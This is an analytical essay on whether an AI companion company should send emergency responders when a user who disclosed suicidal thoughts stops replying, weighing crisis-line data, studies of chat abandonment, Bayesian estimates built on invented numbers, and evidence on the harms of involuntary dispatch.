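Crisis centres told NENA that they had located roughly 90% of chat users when an emergency call centre agreed to contact the internet provider. That figure excludes cases in which the call centre didn't agree. Tracing an IP address also fails if the user hides it with a VPN, and an address that covers a whole block of flats may not identify the right flat. A phone number is more useful, because an emergency centre can ask the carrier to locate the handset. A companion company may have a number for Nadia, or GPS data if she allowed the app to collect it. If it has only her billing address, that could be out of date, and responders may frighten whoever lives there now.

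Crisis services have trouble with location too. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the 988 crisis line still routed texts and chats by area code or zip code in March 2026, so a texter who had moved across the country and kept an old number could reach a centre far from home. The line is due to begin routing texts by approximate location by April 2027.

The company would also need people on duty all night. The Veterans Crisis Line has dedicated staff who call local emergency services, stay in touch with them during the response and record the outcome. From October 2024 to September 2025 it arranged 60,551 emergency dispatches, or about 1,160 a week, according to VA OIG's *Review of Emergency Dispatch and Facility Transport Processes* (2026). Until January 2026 it sent each request to one of several teams, so one could be overloaded while another had little to do. The inspectors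 heard of no case in which this had delayed help. But staff and supervisors reported staffing shortages, most often at weekends and overnight, when Nadia wrote.

A large AI company could face far more cases. If OpenAI sent help to 1% of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users in its weekly estimate, the same share as among 988 callers, it would make about 12,000 requests a week, about ten times as many as the Veterans Crisis Line. The right share for ChatGPT could be much lower or higher, since its users are not 988 callers. The calculation also leaves out the work of rejecting mistaken software flags.

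To meet the 988 Lifeline's standard, staff would have to keep each case open after calling emergency services. If Nadia came back at 2:05 and wrote that she had fallen asleep, they would need to talk to her and tell the dispatcher. If she didn't come back, they would need to find out whether the responders had reached her.

Emergency call centres are local, which is a serious obstacle for a company with users around the world. A 911 call from an office in San Francisco won't reach a dispatcher in Ohio or Kenya. The company would need direct numbers for call centres in every country where it offered this service, staff who could speak to them, and a way to prove that the report was genuine. The 988 Lifeline requires its centres to have a formal relationship with the closest emergency call centre and to try to build links with others nearby. NENA's standard calls for dispatchers to help crisis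 lines, several of which it names, but it makes no provision for AI companies, so a dispatcher might reasonably question who is calling. Veterans Crisis Line staff do contact agencies worldwide, so the task is possible for an organisation with enough staff and standing.

A smaller company could ask a crisis centre to take over part of the work. The 988 Lifeline's policy already covers people who call because they are worried about someone else, and counsellors are meant to try to reach the person at risk directly. Mental Health Minnesota asks worried callers for their name and number, and for the name, number and location of the person at risk. If the danger doesn't seem imminent, a counsellor can ring that person, trying twice within a minute. If there is no answer, the counsellor rings the worried caller back and suggests what to do next. If the danger seems imminent, the counsellor tries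 to connect the caller with the police.

Under such an arrangement, the original Nadia could get a call from a trained counsellor, and the Nadia who stated her intent could get a welfare check. Either would still mean telling strangers what she had written. These procedures are also meant for a worried friend or relative, not a company with many cases every night. GAO counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to 988 between July 2022 and September 2025, or roughly 110,000 a week, so even a small fraction of ChatGPT's weekly cases would be a heavy extra load. The company would have to set up the arrangement in advance and probably pay for it. Until it has that or its own dispatch team, its companion should tell users plainly that it can't send anyone.

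## What silence says about danger

People disagree about whether the company should wait or send help, partly because they have different values and partly because they have different estimates of how much Nadia's silence at 1:45 raises the probability that she is in danger.

A missing reply, such as Nadia's, is evidence of danger only if people in danger stop replying more often than people who are safe. Researchers have a fair idea of how often people in general leave a chat without saying so, but they know much less about how often people do this shortly before a suicide attempt.

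### People who leave crisis chats abruptly

*Detecting premature departure in online text-based counseling using logic-based pattern matching* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studies premature departure, in which a user stops abruptly without saying that they are leaving or agreeing with the counsellor to finish. The researchers used 80% of 575 hand-labelled counselling sessions to develop rules for detecting it from patterns in a transcript, and tested the rules on the rest. They thought that leaving this way might be a sign of higher risk or of dissatisfaction with the service, but they tested only the second idea, by comparing departures with users' ratings of how helpful the session was.

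*Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rules to 6,207 first-time chats with Open Up, a service for young people in Hong Kong, and found that the user left prematurely in 28.6% of them. The true share of contacts that end early is probably higher, because the researchers first excluded the two-thirds of the service's sessions that had fewer than four exchanges of messages. They would also have excluded Nadia's chat if she had sent Open Up her one sentence and then stopped.

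Other services have similar rates. In *Youth supporting youth online*, Boonstra, Simons and colleagues (2026) found that nine of 26 randomly drawn chats from a Dutch peer support service had ended abruptly for unknown reasons, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. People also abandon chatbot conversations about their physical health. *Utilization of Self-Diagnosis Health Chatbots in Real-World Settings* reports that users abandoned 35.6% of 47,684 consultations with a medical chatbot, more than half of those within the first five rounds.

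People who leave early seem to be in more distress than those who stay. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4 label each message as positive, neutral or negative, then grouped the chats by how the user's mood changed. In 63.1% of chats the mood dipped and then recovered, and in 18.0% it got worse and stayed low. Users in the second group had almost ten times the odds of having left prematurely (odds ratio 9.76).

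Some of this seemingly strong evidence that silence is a bad sign may come from the method. The chats that recovered improved mostly in the last two-fifths of the session. Someone who left during the dip would not have reached that point, so the researchers could have classed the chat as worsening because the user left. The worsening group also had only slightly higher odds of recent thoughts of self-harm or suicide (odds ratio 1.28), and the study didn't follow anyone after the chat to find out who came to harm.

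Two trials of online treatment suggest that people who stop responding are somewhat worse off on average. In *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Solution-Focused Brief Chat Treatment for Depressed Adolescents*, participants who skipped the second follow-up had reported more suicidal thoughts at the start. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, early dropouts had averaged 9.2 on a depression questionnaire, compared with 7.3 for those who stayed. These people were ignoring research surveys, which is very different from leaving a chat during a crisis.

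The service's own last message can also end a conversation. Quebec's suicide prevention platform asks chat users questions before connecting them to a counsellor. According to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, only 4% dropped out over five questions about suicidal thoughts. But when the platform asked for a first name or alias, only 46.5% answered. That question came last, so some people may have lost patience, but others probably left because they didn't want to be identified.

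Boonstra and colleagues found that young people gave less engaged replies after advice or a closed (yes-or-no) question. Closed questions naturally get shorter answers, which partly explains the result. Still, Nadia may have stopped writing because of her companion's message, which gave her a phone number followed by a closed question, "Are you safe right now?"

### What people did after talking to an AI

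The survey by Ajmani and colleagues is the closest to a direct account of what happens after such a conversation. They recruited respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a US charity, in May and June 2025. Each respondent spent about 45 minutes writing about the one occasion they remembered best and received a $50 gift card.

The 16% who went to sleep were only about eight people. Another 60% took a step the researchers consider helpful: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. If none of them wrote to the chatbot again, the company would have seen the same silence in every case.

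No respondent reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person got frustrated with being told to call and went to bed. If Nadia is like these respondents, she is more likely to be asleep at 1:45 than on the phone with 988.

Ajmani and colleagues treat going to sleep as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, and often it must be. But their survey misses anyone who died after talking to a chatbot or was too unwell to write for 45 minutes. Only four respondents had been actively suicidal. The survey shows that silence often has a harmless cause, but it can't show how often the cause is a suicide attempt. To learn that, researchers would have to link chat records to hospital and death records, and nobody seems to have published such a study for AI companions.

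### How fast a crisis moves

A company can recognise silence only after some time has passed, which is already too late for some people. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 74.4% said they had acted within ten minutes of deciding to, and 47.6% within ten minutes of the first suicidal thought of that episode.

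Other studies give somewhat longer times. *When?*, a page from Harvard's Means Matter project, cites research with people who had nearly died in an attempt: 24% had acted within five minutes of deciding, and another 47% within an hour. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, reports a median of 30 minutes for the whole process among people in India, and the middle half of cases lasted between five minutes and two hours. By any of these figures, a check-in at 1:43 would come too late for many of the people who act fastest.

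These accounts also rely on survivors' memories. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that people may play down or exaggerate what they did, and that fatal attempts may develop differently from nonfatal ones. In their sample, patients who took longer to act were more intent on dying. If such people are also more likely to die, interviews with survivors will make suicidal crises look shorter than they are.

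*Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) avoided much of the problem with memory by surveying people during their daily lives. For six weeks, 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts used their phones to rate their desire and intent to kill themselves. Some surveys came hours apart and others every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A person's intent helped predict their later intent for only two to three hours, while their desire helped predict their later desire for about 20 hours.

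If Nadia had said at 1:12 that she intended to die, her words would therefore be a fair guide to her intent until three or four in the morning. By breakfast they would be a poor guide to her intent, though still some guide to how much she wanted to die. A silence that lasts until then is hard to interpret, because the worst of the crisis has probably passed, whether or not she was harmed. Help sent at eight might still save someone who was injured in the night, but it would usually be too late to prevent an attempt.

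Even people who are paid to respond leave gaps. Coppersmith's participants earned 25 cents per survey, and each completed between 5 and 456 of them. From the widely spaced surveys alone, the researchers estimated that severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours, but adding the surveys sent ten minutes apart lowered the estimate to 1.4 hours. A companion that hears from Nadia only when she chooses to write can easily miss both the start and the end of a crisis.

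### How much a missing reply changes the odds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 users send a message like Nadia's and 100 of them attempt suicide within a day. Of those 100, 90 go silent after the disclosure. Of the other 99,900, 40% (39,960 people) also go silent. A company that flagged every silence would flag 40,050 users, and 90 of them, or one in 445, would attempt suicide. It would miss the other 10 who attempt suicide, because they kept writing.

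Before Nadia stopped replying, the chance that she was in danger was 0.1%. Her silence has roughly doubled it, to 0.22%. This figure follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Because 90% of endangered users go silent, compared with 40% of safe users, silence multiplies the odds of danger by 90/40, or 2.25. This number is called the likelihood ratio.

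The share of safe users who go silent (40%) matters more here than the share of users in danger who do (90%). Even if every user in danger went silent, the ratio between the two would rise only to 2.5. If safe users left at the 28.6% rate Fu and colleagues found in Hong Kong, the ratio could not exceed 3.5.

A reply would change the estimated odds of danger more than silence does. Of the 59,950 users who keep writing, 10 are in danger, about one in 6,000. This is a good reason to make replying easy, although a user in danger can also write "I'm fine".

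Now suppose Nadia had written that she had already done something to end her life. Some messages like this will be fiction, a test of the chatbot, or a report of something that could not have killed anyone. Assume that 30% (another invented figure) describe a real attempt in progress, and that users go silent at the same rates as before. Of 1,000 people who send such a message, 300 are in danger and 270 of them go silent. Of the 700 who aren't in danger, 280 go silent. If Nadia went silent, she would be one of 550 people, 270 of them in danger, so the probability that she is in danger would rise from 30% to about 49%.

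The table also includes an intermediate case, in which Nadia says she means to die before morning and has the means. All the percentages in the table are calculated from invented numbers.

| What the user wrote | Chance of danger from the message alone | If the user goes silent | If the user replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.1% | 0.22% | 0.02% |
| Intent to die tonight, with the means | 5% | 11% | 0.9% |
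| An attempt in progress | 30% | 49% | 7% |

What Nadia wrote before she stopped matters much more than the fact that she stopped. Going from the first message to the last raises the probability from 0.1% to 30%, while silence at most roughly doubles it. At 30%, the company has no reason to wait for a reply, because it should already be trying to get help to her and a reply alone would not make her safe.

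The example probably understates how strongly silence indicates danger after a reported attempt. A person who is losing consciousness can't answer, while someone who was joking may write back quickly once the companion takes the message seriously, so the likelihood ratio would be higher than 2.25. For ordinary disclosures at night it may be lower, because safe users also go silent when they fall asleep.

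### Whether better prediction would help

The one-in-1,000 starting point is a reasonable order of magnitude for people who have just disclosed suicidal thoughts. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 2.1% of people discharged from a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within four weeks, an average of about one in 1,300 a day. The hours after a disclosure may be more dangerous than an average day after discharge.

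Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of algorithms that try to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. The likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, far better than the 2.25 for silence in the invented example. Yet only 6% of the people the algorithms flagged for suicide later died by suicide. For self-harm, the share was 16 or 17%, depending on the type of study. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the algorithms also classed more than half of those who later died by suicide or harmed themselves as low risk. They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to use for deciding who should get help.

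A company would find the task even harder because it needs to know whether a user is in danger tonight, whereas many of these studies looked a year or more ahead. Fewer people come to harm in a shorter period, so an equally accurate algorithm will be wrong about a larger share of the people it flags.

A more optimistic review, *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, covers 104 studies and rates prediction as good on average. Among the studies that reported it, the average share of flagged people who were true cases was 41%, with a range from 2% to 100%. Spittal and colleagues explain that such high figures can arise because researchers often build samples in which half the people are known cases. An algorithm's flags will be right far more often in such a sample than among a company's users. The 104-study review also includes predictions of suicidal thoughts, which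 are much more common than attempts. Spittal's lower figures are therefore the better guide for a company deciding whether to act on a flag.

Software that reads the conversation might do better than software that reads health records. The model in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* missed 38% of higher-risk encounters on a US crisis chat service and wrongly flagged 7.1% of lower-risk ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 9. But the model was sorting conversations by level of risk, which is easier than predicting who will attempt suicide that night.

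People also leave things out. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* looked at people who had had suicidal thoughts but said they had never made a plan. When asked more specific questions, 29% reported having taken preparatory steps. Some users who send exactly what Nadia sent will be much closer to an attempt than their words suggest, and the companion can't tell which ones from their silence.

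### Signals that could sharpen the picture

A company could look for a more specific sign than a missing reply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the 90 silent users in danger also show this sign, and only 2% of the silent users who are safe do. The likelihood ratio for the sign would be 25, well above anything Spittal and colleagues found when they pooled results. The company would then flag 844 people instead of 40,050, and about one in 19 of them would be in danger. It would also miss 55 of the original 100 users in danger.

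An unfinished message is one possible signal. Many chat apps can detect when a user is typing. If Nadia started typing at 1:14 and never pressed send, she was at least awake and had something to say, though she might then have changed her mind or lost her connection. The app can record that she typed without storing the text. Keeping the draft might reveal much more, but it would expose sentences she may have decided not to send. Users who found out might stop writing out their thoughts in the app.

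A goodbye is easier to detect but also easier to misread. Xu's rules don't count a departure as premature if the user announces it. Software that treated every farewell as a sign of safety would make a dangerous mistake with someone who wrote "thank you for everything, goodbye" after an evening of talking about death. The companion has to interpret the farewell in light of what came before it, perhaps over several weeks, so the company would need to keep and analyse intimate conversations for longer.

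Many people give no warning before a suicide attempt. Of the 82 patients in Deisenhammer's study, 63 had been in touch with somebody between their first suicidal thought and the attempt. Sixteen told that person they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had given some hint.

A company could go further and look for warning signs before a user mentions suicide. *Network-based prediction of the disclosure of ideation about self-harm and suicide* uses the language of counselling chats to predict which users will disclose such thoughts. A companion that did this would have to analyse every user's messages for signs of suicidal thoughts, including messages from the great majority who never have them.

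A break from habit takes longer to show. Nadia writes on most evenings, so the company couldn't notice a missed one until Tuesday night, about 20 hours after her disclosure. By then, most of the short crises that Coppersmith and colleagues recorded would be over. Long pauses are also normal in messaging. The German youth service krisenchat treats messages as part of the same chat unless more than 12 hours pass between them (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*). To do better than a fixed time limit, the company would have to record when Nadia is usually awake and when she usually wants to talk.

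The hour of the disclosure adds little evidence about danger. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which suicide attempts peaked between midnight and 3 a.m., which may justify some extra concern about a message sent at 1:12 a.m. But *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* found that krisenchat users with suicidal thoughts first wrote at about the same times of day as other users.

Activity elsewhere could be the company's best evidence of whether Nadia is alive. If she used the same account on her laptop at 1:30, the company already has a record of it and needs no new permission from her phone. Unlocking the phone, opening another app or walking to the kitchen would also be signs of life, but the companion would need access to much of what she does on the device to detect them. None of this activity would show that she was safe, since a person can be active while preparing a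 suicide attempt.

If the company saw no activity at all, the user would most likely be asleep. A watch that measured pulse and breathing might help to tell sleep from a medical emergency, but the user would have to wear it to bed and let the company monitor the readings all night. Few users are likely to agree to that, and those who want to keep their suicidal thoughts secret have the most reason to refuse.

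## Whether uninvited help does more good than harm

Suppose the company responds to Nadia's silence by asking the police to visit her. The visit could save her life, or it could frighten or injure her. It could also lead other users who hear about it to tell their own companions less. If enough of them do, a policy of such visits could increase deaths overall, even if it helps the people visited.

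### How often responders come without consent

The 988 Lifeline tells the public that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services and that callers consent to over half of those dispatches. Drapeau (2024) gives the underlying data in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, written on behalf of Vibrant, the non-profit that runs the line. From October 2019 to September 2023, the local centres that reported these data answered 1,968,317 calls and sent emergency services in response to 38,759 (2.0%). They recorded 16,779 of these dispatches as voluntary and 16,402 as involuntary. In the other 5,578, responders couldn't find the person, and the centres did not record whether the caller had agreed.

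Callers at these centres definitely consented to 43% of all dispatches. The share rises to over half only if one excludes the dispatches that found no one. Those were about one in seven, even though the centre had just been on the phone with the caller. A company that has only an old billing address for a silent user might fail to find people more often.

Trans Lifeline, which runs its own hotline and opposes sending help without consent, argues that the true share of calls that lead to a dispatch is probably far higher than 988's figure of 2%. It cites a survey of US states in which an average of 3.6% of crisis calls led to a police dispatch, with 17.3% in the highest state. But that survey included crisis lines outside 988, and a few high figures raised the average. The median state reported 2.0%. The survey doesn't refute the 988 figure, but it suggests that a caller's chance of meeting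 the police depends heavily on where they live. Drapeau quotes an older sample of four centres in which the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Centres also chose whether to report, and the number of local centres that reported fell from 92 to 20 over the four years, so the national rate is a reasonable estimate rather than a full count.

### Callers at imminent risk

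Most people who contact 988 are not about to kill themselves, so we can learn little from the 2% figure about those who are. Gould and colleagues (2016), whose results Drapeau summarises, studied 491 calls from 2012 that counsellors at eight centres judged to involve imminent risk. Counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's cooperation on 19.1% of these calls and without it on 24.6%. In 192 calls, or 39%, the risk fell enough during the call that the counsellor saw no need to send emergency services. In most of the remaining calls, counsellors found a less invasive option, such as the caller agreeing to go to hospital.

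Three-quarters of these callers therefore avoided involuntary dispatch, largely because a counsellor could keep talking to them. That isn't possible with Nadia once she stops replying. If a company applied the crisis line's dispatch threshold to silent users, it would probably send help without consent much more often than the crisis line does.

A company reporting Nadia would be in the position of a worried relative who rings 988, so calls about another person give some idea of how often emergency services would become involved. In a later study by Gould and colleagues, 58.1% of imminent-risk calls from such third parties involved emergency services. This was more likely when nobody could be sure whether an attempt was in progress, as is often the case with a silent user. During six months of 2021, the centres that reported to Vibrant recorded 1,316 involuntary and 744 voluntary dispatches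 on third-party calls.

When an attempt was already in progress, counsellors in the 2016 study sent help on about 77% of calls, usually without the caller's cooperation. A decade earlier, counsellors were much less likely to act. Mishara and colleagues listened to crisis calls in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 attempts in progress. Emergency services went to six of these callers. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor took no steps towards a rescue. According to Drapeau, the Lifeline wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response. Anyone who wants to end involuntary dispatch altogether has to explain what should happen in calls like those ten.

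### What happens after responders arrive

Gould and colleagues' 2016 figures come from forms that counsellors filled in about their own calls, so the figures cover what the counsellors did but not whether the callers survived. No one seems to have published a study that compares people who received an involuntary dispatch with similar people who did not, so the number of lives it saves is unknown.

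Some of the necessary information probably exists, since 988 centres must check whether responders reached the person. Trans Lifeline asked the federal agency that oversees 988 for data on emergency interventions. The agency took two years to acknowledge the first request, and its partial reply contained nothing on these interventions. Of the 988-affiliated hotlines the researchers approached, only the Trevor Project, which serves LGBTQ+ young people, completed their data form.

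The researchers also surveyed 210 people who had been through a mental health crisis. Only 17 had received an emergency response through a hotline, and 11 of those had consented. Of the 17, 11 called the response somewhat or very helpful and, in a separate question, 12 called it somewhat or very harmful, so at least six found it both. Palmer (2025), in *Trans Lifeline's Safe Hotlines Study*, gives the figure for harm, 70.6%, but not the one for helpfulness, which makes the experience sound more one-sided than it was.

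The harms could be serious. Of the 16 people who answered a question about the responders' conduct, four reported threats of violence and one reported physical or sexual violence. Five of the 17 respondents had a trauma reaction such as flashbacks or disturbed sleep, and three people lost a job. Five of the seven trans respondents called the response very harmful, compared with one of the other ten. Five of the six people with a physical disability or chronic illness also called it very harmful. The sample is far too small to show how common such experiences are, and the survey could not include anyone who had died, whether or not they had received help.

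Trans Lifeline also cites estimates that people who seem mentally ill are sixteen times as likely as others to be killed in police encounters, and that they make up between a quarter and half of all those killed. The estimates give good reason for caution, but they cover every kind of encounter, including reports of crimes and weapons, so they don't show how often a wellness check ends in a death. To calculate the risk of death or injury, researchers would need to know how many wellness checks take place and how many people are killed or injured during them.

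What the company tells the dispatcher may affect how dangerous the police response is. Trans Lifeline cites research in which 911 operators who overstated a risk made officers more likely to approach aggressively. A company calling about Nadia should therefore avoid guessing. It can pass on what she wrote and when, and say that it doesn't know whether she has harmed herself or has a weapon.

If Nadia is asleep and doesn't hear the knock, officers may break down the door, and she may have to pay for the repair. That would be a bad night, but it would not normally kill her. Supporters of dispatch therefore argue that a false alarm, unlike a death, can be put right.

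### Borderline cases in hospital

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of involuntary hospitalisation, weakens that argument. It covers people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors had evaluated for an involuntary stay. Some doctors were more willing than others to hospitalise patients, and chance largely determined which doctor a person saw, so the researchers could compare similar people assessed by stricter and more lenient doctors.

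Researchers studied people whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others would have let go. Hospitalisation roughly doubled their risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the following three months, and also their risk of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that the stay had disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may partly explain the results.

An unnecessary dispatch could therefore contribute to a death if it leads to an unnecessary hospital stay. Suppose officers find Nadia awake at 2:30. She admits she has thought about suicide but insists she is safe. The study is about patients like her, whom one doctor might hospitalize and another might send home.

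The study's method also explains why its results don't cover clear emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict doctors hospitalise 90 of every 100 people they see and lenient doctors hospitalise 70. If the strict doctors would admit everyone the lenient ones would, 70 people go to hospital whichever doctor they see, and 10 go home. Only the treatment of the other 20 depends on the doctor. Comparing the doctors' patients can therefore show how hospitalisation affects those 20, but not how it affects the 70, who might benefit greatly.

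Someone whom responders find unconscious after an attempt needs emergency medicine, whether or not a psychiatric stay follows. Everyone in the Allegheny study had already reached an evaluation, so the researchers did not compare sending help with leaving a person alone. Their results strongly support caution about dispatch when the danger is doubtful, but they don't justify withholding an ambulance from someone who reports an attempt in progress.

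### Whether people stop disclosing

Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults in which 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they might be forced to go to hospital. People with these concerns may still call, so the poll doesn't show how many are deterred.

Trans Lifeline surveyed 210 people. Of the 86 who had talked to a hotline, 54 said they would not feel comfortable disclosing how suicidal they were if they knew that 911 could trace their location to send responders, 24 said they would, and eight were unsure. Of all 210, 75 said they were unlikely to contact a hotline in future, and 66 of those gave emergency responders, including police, as a reason.

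These results can't simply be applied to the general public. The researchers recruited through their own networks and deliberately sought people of colour and hotline users, and just over half of the final sample was trans. They first advertised the survey openly with a $40 gift card, then discarded 171 responses from that round as fraudulent. For the second round, they tightened their checks and kept the survey off social media. Trans Lifeline also helped pay for the research, and it argues in the report that the kind of hotline it favours loses out on funding by staying outside 988.

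The answers also differed sharply within the sample. Of the 54 trans hotline users, 41 would not be comfortable disclosing under those conditions. Of the other 32 users, 13 would not and 17 would. Involuntary dispatch may therefore discourage disclosure much more in some groups than in others. KFF's *Utilization of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline’s LGBTQ Service* notes that LGBT adults report more difficulty with the usual police response to a mental health crisis call. The Trevor Project's *988 Lifeline and Crisis Services Use Among LGBTQ Young People* describes how young LGBTQ+ people have also had fewer places to get help since 988's specialised service for them closed in July 2025.

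The researchers' 26 interviews suggest that some people keep calling but change what they say. One interviewee begins every call by denying being a danger to anyone, even when actively suicidal, then tries to sound distressed enough that the operator won't hang up. If companion users did the same, the company would lose the information it needs to judge risk. It would miss more people in danger and might send help to people who were simply more candid.

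Another interviewee objected to being asked whether they were safe, because it felt like a request to reassure the operator, and said "those are the calls that I might hang up on". Nadia's companion asked her almost the same question just before she went silent.

Careful rules may not prevent all of this. Several interviewees hadn't known that a hotline could send the police, and those who knew had mostly learned it from their own experience or from friends and relatives. A company could limit dispatch to attempts in progress and explain this clearly, but users might still hear only that somebody told a chatbot about suicide and the police came.

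Confiding in friends and family carries a similar risk. Palmer reports that emergency responders became involved for 28.6% of people in the survey who sought help from their personal network, compared with 19.8% of those who used a hotline. The figures don't show who called the responders or whether the person wanted them, but they suggest that alerting Nadia's sister could also lead to a police visit.

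### What companion users prefer

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed people closer to Nadia's situation: all of them had used AI for emotional support, and just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They ranked six possible chatbot replies to an imagined user who discloses suicidal thoughts:

- show standard crisis resources immediately, before continuing;
- acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources;
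- ask a few questions about safety and context, then offer more tailored resources;
- ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options;
- continue the conversation, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear;
- connect the person to a human immediately.

Respondents ranked acknowledgement followed by crisis resources highest, which is close to what Nadia's companion did at 1:12. They were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, with slightly more ranking it last than first.

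The preference for resources or a handover over further conversation weakened as respondents' own risk rose. Among people with two or more markers of risk, the highest-risk group, it averaged +0.07 on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, this group favored resources and handovers about as much as further conversation, so the weaker preference did not amount to opposition.

Nobody in the survey ranked an ambulance, a police visit or a message to a relative, and the imagined user had not gone silent. The results therefore don't show whether someone who dislikes an immediate handover would dislike a police visit even more, or would accept an ambulance for a person who has stopped responding.

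The survey does show some of the reasons for the caution. One in five respondents had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody to watch him if the respondent went into hospital. For 16.3% of respondents, AI was the only support they used, and most of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If they stopped confiding in a chatbot, quite possibly nobody else would know.

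Nearly all respondents whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support thought that it should. But people who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. People who were already willing to reach out may have received more such suggestions, so the survey can't show that the suggestions worked. Still, helping Nadia write to her sister before she leaves the chat seems promising.

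### When risk may shape the preference

A suicidal person's wish to have no one involved may come from the crisis. People at risk often believe that they are a burden, and someone who believes this will naturally resist having strangers or relatives sent to their door. If this is why people's preference for a handover weakens as their risk rises, a company that simply followed that preference would offer the least help to the people in the most danger.

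But people at higher risk may also know more about what uninvited help can involve, since some of them have been through a forced hospital stay or a bad encounter with the police. The carer's worry about a husband with Alzheimer's was a realistic judgement about the harm a hospital stay would do. Respondents were also answering a survey about an imagined user, and many were probably not in crisis at the time, so their answers may be closer to Nadia's choices on an ordinary afternoon in March than to anything she might decide at 1:12.

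A single survey can't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by asking the same people repeatedly, during and between crises, and recording their past experience of emergency care. If people reject a handover only during a crisis, that would support overriding them. If they also reject it in calm periods, their objection is much harder to dismiss as a symptom.

For now, a company can use users' preferences to decide how to respond, such as what to offer first and whether to ask before involving another person. It shouldn't use them to decide whether to call an ambulance for someone who has reported an attempt and stopped replying. The danger is immediate, and a general preference about chatbot replies is poor evidence that this person would refuse to be saved.

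The argument about deterrence doesn't depend on whether users' preferences are sound. Users who feared a police visit only because of their illness would still disclose less, and the company would lose the chance to help them.

### Lives saved and disclosures lost

The benefit of sending responders is the number of visits times the share of people who would otherwise die and whom responders reach in time, minus the deaths the visits cause. The harm from lost disclosures is the number of users who would have disclosed, times the share who now keep quiet, times how much disclosing would have lowered their risk of death.

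Suppose 100,000 users disclose a crisis in a year and the company sends help to 1,000 who go silent. The share of those 1,000 who are in danger depends on what they wrote, and this example uses the invented percentages from the previous section. Suppose also that one attempt in ten would be fatal without help, and that responders prevent four in ten of those deaths. Finally, suppose that every 1,000 visits cause one death, through violence or the effects of a forced hospital stay.

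| What the user wrote before going silent | Attempts among 1,000 people visited | Deaths prevented | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Intent to die tonight, with the means | 110 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| An attempt in progress | 490 | 19.6 | 18.6 |

In this example, sending help to everyone who wrote what Nadia wrote would lead to slightly more deaths than it prevented, even if only one visit in 10,000 caused a death, because so few of the people visited are in danger. This comparison doesn't include the harm done if people stop disclosing crises.

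For stated intent, whether dispatch does more good than harm depends on how much confiding in the companion lowers a person's risk of death. If confiding lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, the 100,000 disclosures prevent ten deaths, and dispatch does more good than harm unless over a third of users stop disclosing. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 2,000, the disclosures prevent 50 deaths, and dispatch does more harm than good once 7% of users stop. For attempts in progress, dispatch does more good than harm on the first assumption even if all users stop disclosing, and on the second unless more than 37% stop.

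No one has reliable figures for how many deaths dispatch prevents or causes, how many users would change what they write, or how much disclosing to a companion protects them. Disclosing might even do more harm than good, if Sophie Rottenberg's mother is right that a chatbot can keep someone from opening up to people who could help.

A company could estimate part of the deterrent effect by introducing dispatch in one country before another and comparing how often users in each country disclosed before and after the change. This would miss people who still disclosed but played down their intent. Measuring the effect on deaths would be harder, because the company would need to link its records to death records and wait years for enough cases.

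### Mobile crisis teams

Uninvited help can come from a mobile crisis team instead of the police. These teams usually consist of mental health workers, such as social workers, nurses or therapists, who travel to the person, try to calm the situation and arrange further support. The 988 Lifeline accepts that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people and lists mobile crisis teams among the alternatives it prefers.

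A team would suit Nadia better if she had only stated her intent than if she had already acted. Its members could talk to her at the door and help her decide whether she needed to go to hospital, which might avoid some doubtful admissions like those in the Allegheny study. They probably couldn't force a locked door, and someone who has already taken a step to end their life needs an ambulance first.

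Trans Lifeline warns that some mobile crisis teams travel with police officers or call them after arriving. Only two of the 17 people in its survey who had an emergency response met a mobile crisis team, so the survey can't show whether people find these teams less harmful. A visit from strangers would still reveal that Nadia had confided in someone, and that alone would deter some users.

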